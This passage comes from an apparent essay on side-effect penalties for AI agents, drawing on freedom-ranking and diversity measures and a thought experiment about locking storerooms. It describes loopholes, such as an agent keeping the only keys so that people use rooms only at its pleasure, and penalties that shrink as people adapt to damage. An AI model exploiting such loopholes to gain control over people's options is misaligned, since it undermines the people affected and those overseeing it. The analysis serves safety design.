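Working out which preferences are reasonable is harder. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes two approaches. One starts from a general standard, such as the preferences held by a large enough share of society, but people disagree about the standard. The other derives a person's reasonable preferences from their deeper values, which requires knowing how each value ranks the options. The person may not know this, and an observer can't easily find out.

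Using people's actual preferences avoids these problems but creates a loophole. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education, after which he comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preferences, he has lost nothing. A penalty that kept up with people's current preferences would similarly shrink as they got used to the damage, so the designer should settle which states pass before the agent acts. (Costella thinks that a ranking can still use actual preferences if it uses them to judge which options let people express what they care about.)

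House fires are easy to judge, but a state that nobody wants today is harder to judge if someone may need it later. A stopped production line is usually a failure, but stopping it is essential in an emergency. Demolishing a building is a disaster if people are inside, though a developer may have ordered the demolition. The designer should therefore ask whether a reasonable person would choose the state in any plausible circumstances.

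*Autonomy and Options* goes further and argues that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respects for their range of choice to be adequate. It also notes that people have an interest in being able to give up good options, for instance by marrying. No pass mark can handle this case, because an agent that helps someone make a binding commitment closes off options that would all pass. The agent will help only if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

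### Near-duplicates as insurance

Suppose again that each storeroom has an independent 10% chance of being lost before someone needs it. Each spare makes it more likely that at least one will survive, yet a measure that gives weight to "being a storeroom" but not to individual rooms assigns no penalty for locking a spare.

| Storerooms open at first | Chance that at least one survives | Fall in that chance after locking one |
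| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

Counting is wrong here too, because it values every spare equally, when each further spare is worth a tenth of the one before. Y leaves ten storerooms open, so the chance of losing them all is still only one in ten billion.

The expected diversity that Nehring and Puppe use for endangered species handles spares well. For an option set S, it is

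E[v(S)] = Σ over attributes A of λ_A · P(at least one member of S with attribute A survives)

With the earlier weights of 1 for each kind and 0.001 for each storeroom, the penalty for locking one of the last two storerooms is now 0.0909 instead of 0.001. The penalty for locking the workshop is 0.9.

Nehring and Puppe also give a reason to average in this way. Suppose someone ranks lotteries over option sets by the expected value of some function, and never prefers one lottery to another that makes every attribute at least as likely to survive. The function must then be a diversity function with no negative weights.

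#### When the copies fail together

The figures above depend heavily on the storerooms being lost independently. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that a fire destroys every storeroom, and that each room's overall chance of survival is still 0.9. A second storeroom then raises the chance of keeping at least one to only 0.947, and no number of storerooms can raise it above 0.95.

A spare storeroom in another building would be a better backup, because the same event is less likely to destroy both. But a designer may have left location out when deciding that the storerooms were near-duplicates, since rooms in different places can be equally useful.

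Expected diversity can represent both facts, because the weights describe what the options have in common and the probabilities describe which of them are likely to disappear together. Nehring and Puppe account for the importance of a keystone species this way, through its effect on other species' chances of survival, without giving it extra weight. In the hall, disabling a fuse box that kept every room usable would get a large penalty for the same reason.

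#### Why reachability can miss the risk

Although reachability is a probability, it often misses these risks even when the model includes fires, because R assumes that the best policy starts immediately. An agent that can enter c1 in one move, before any fire, is certain to reach a storeroom whether there is one or a hundred. People who need a storeroom next year may have to reach it after a fire.

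To test for this fault, the designer must therefore run the model forward with the agent doing nothing, let rooms fail at random, and only then compute which kinds of room remain reachable. Averaging over many runs gives the expected penalty. If the expected penalty for locking one of two storerooms is still no higher than it was without failures, the penalty does not account for spares.

How much a spare room helps depends heavily on the length of the delay. If each room has a 10% chance of being lost in any year, a spare raises the chance of having a storeroom after one year by 9 percentage points, from 90% to 99%. After seven years, it raises the chance by 25 points, from 48% to 73%.

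#### Options that depend on someone's goodwill

Suppose the agent replaces every lock in the building, keeps the only key and leaves all the doors open. No room has become less reachable, and the doors may even be very unlikely to ever close. But people can now use the rooms only as long as the agent allows it.

Cote illustrates this problem with the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave may be as likely as a free person to succeed at whatever they attempt, so a measure based on probabilities can rate the two equally, even though the master could stop the slave at any moment.

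Cote's solution is to grade each option by how much the world would have to change before the option disappeared. An option gets 0 if it is unavailable now and 1 if it would remain available in every possible situation within some chosen range. Any other option gets the distance to the nearest situation without it, divided by the range. Adding up the grades gives a version of the counting rule that accounts for how robustly each option is available.

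Carter and Shnayderman object that there is always some nearby situation, however unlikely, in which a person dies and loses everything, so every grade would be close to zero. Cote suggests measuring the size of the whole region of situations in which the option remains available, or considering only arbitrary interference by other people.

A plain sum of grades would bring back the original fault, because a hundred robust storerooms would again outweigh one robust workshop. Cote allows for versions that take diversity into account. A penalty could sensibly grade each kind of room instead of each room. If one person holds the key to c1 and another the key to c2, both would have to change their minds for the last storeroom to be lost. Once the agent has taken all the keys, one decision is enough, so the grade of every kind falls.

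Diversity is much harder to calculate than a survival probability. People's judgements about how far apart two possible situations are are often vague, so Cote accepts a ranking only when every admissible way of measuring the distance supports it. This leaves many sets unranked, but a penalty has to be a number. Diversity grades also can't replace probabilities, because they ignore how likely a person is to succeed. Cote concludes that each kind of measure leaves out something that the other captures.

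### Whose differences count

The storerooms differ only in the number on the door. Suppose 99 people still regard them as near-duplicates, but one person collects hand-painted door numbers and considers any two rooms as different as a workshop and a library. For the collector, every pair of end states is 10 apart, and the penalty with similarity in both places gives the same result as counting.

The designer could combine these judgements in several ways. The table leaves out the burnt house.

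| Similarity judgements used | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The other 99 people's | 0.332 | 0.003 | 0.337 |
| The collector's | 0.010 | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| Average of all 100 similarities | 0.331 | 0.006 | 0.339 |
| Average of all 100 penalties | 0.329 | 0.012 | 0.343 |
| Lowest similarity anyone gives | 0.010 | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| Largest penalty anyone gives | 0.332 | 0.882 | 0.980 |

The first two rows test for this fault. If the actions rank differently under two people's similarities, the result will depend on how the designer combines them.

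Averaging the penalties is better than averaging the similarities. Averaging the similarities first makes any two storerooms 98% alike, so each open room counts as a 98% replacement for a locked one, although nobody in the building sees the rooms that way. Averaging the penalties counts the collector's full loss and divides it by a hundred, which makes the penalty for Y twice as large.

Being cautious about similarity judgements can also backfire. Taking the lowest similarity that anyone gives to each pair reduces the penalty for locking the workshop from 0.332 to 0.010, because the weights have to add up to 1 and treating every storeroom as distinctive takes weight away from the workshop. Computing the penalty from each person's judgements separately and using the largest avoids this.

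Even so, using the largest penalty lets one collector determine the result. If β is just high enough to stop the agent from locking the workshop for 1 unit of reward, the agent will lock ninety storerooms only for a gain of more than 2.7 units, even if there are a million other people. With average penalties, the agent will lock them for any gain above 0.036 units, and Y is penalized more than X only when collectors make up more than about 27% of the group. The average therefore works well for nearly everyone but gives the collector very little protection.

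#### Unanimity and averages

Foster describes a similar choice for someone who doesn't yet know what they will prefer. Under one approach, a set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. This unanimity rule can rank some sets even when the possible preferences conflict. In Foster's example, Kamala wants films with dancing and no fights on some nights and the reverse on others, and her two rankings of four films are exact opposites. In either mood, she is better off choosing between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than between the two films in the middle.

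The hundred people all agree that Z is worse than Y, but they disagree about X and Y. A designer who requires unanimity can therefore rank Z below Y but cannot rank X against Y.

The other approach, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, gives each possible preference a probability and averages the value of the best option under each one. This always produces a number, which a penalty needs.

Neither unanimity nor averaging works if the designer admits every conceivable preference. Unanimity then ranks a set only against its own subsets, and averaging can reduce to the counting rule when all preferences are equally likely. The designer has to decide which preferences to include, and that decision can matter more than the choice between the two methods.

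Cote proposes to remove some of the designer's opinion by defining the dissimilarity of two options as the probability that a person is not indifferent between them. If only one person in a hundred, a collector, cares about the difference between two storerooms, their dissimilarity is 0.01. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, hold that any judgement of dissimilarity depends on values. Cote answers that this one is only a factual claim about people's preferences.

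That seems right about the measurement, but the designer still has to choose whose preferences to measure. The definition also gives the same result whether the collector has a slight preference or has spent a lifetime on the collection. Cote's alternative, which uses the expected strength of people's preferences, would distinguish these cases, but the designer would then have to compare how strong different people's preferences are.

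For most penalties, the average is probably the better default, with the largest individual penalty as a warning. For X, the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.329 and 0.332. For Y, they are 0.012 and 0.882, which suggests that someone would lose far more than the average indicates. The agent could stop and ask before locking the doors, and the designer could then give the collection its own weight. This protects only people whose judgements are in the sample, so a collector whom nobody surveyed would still lose the door numbers.
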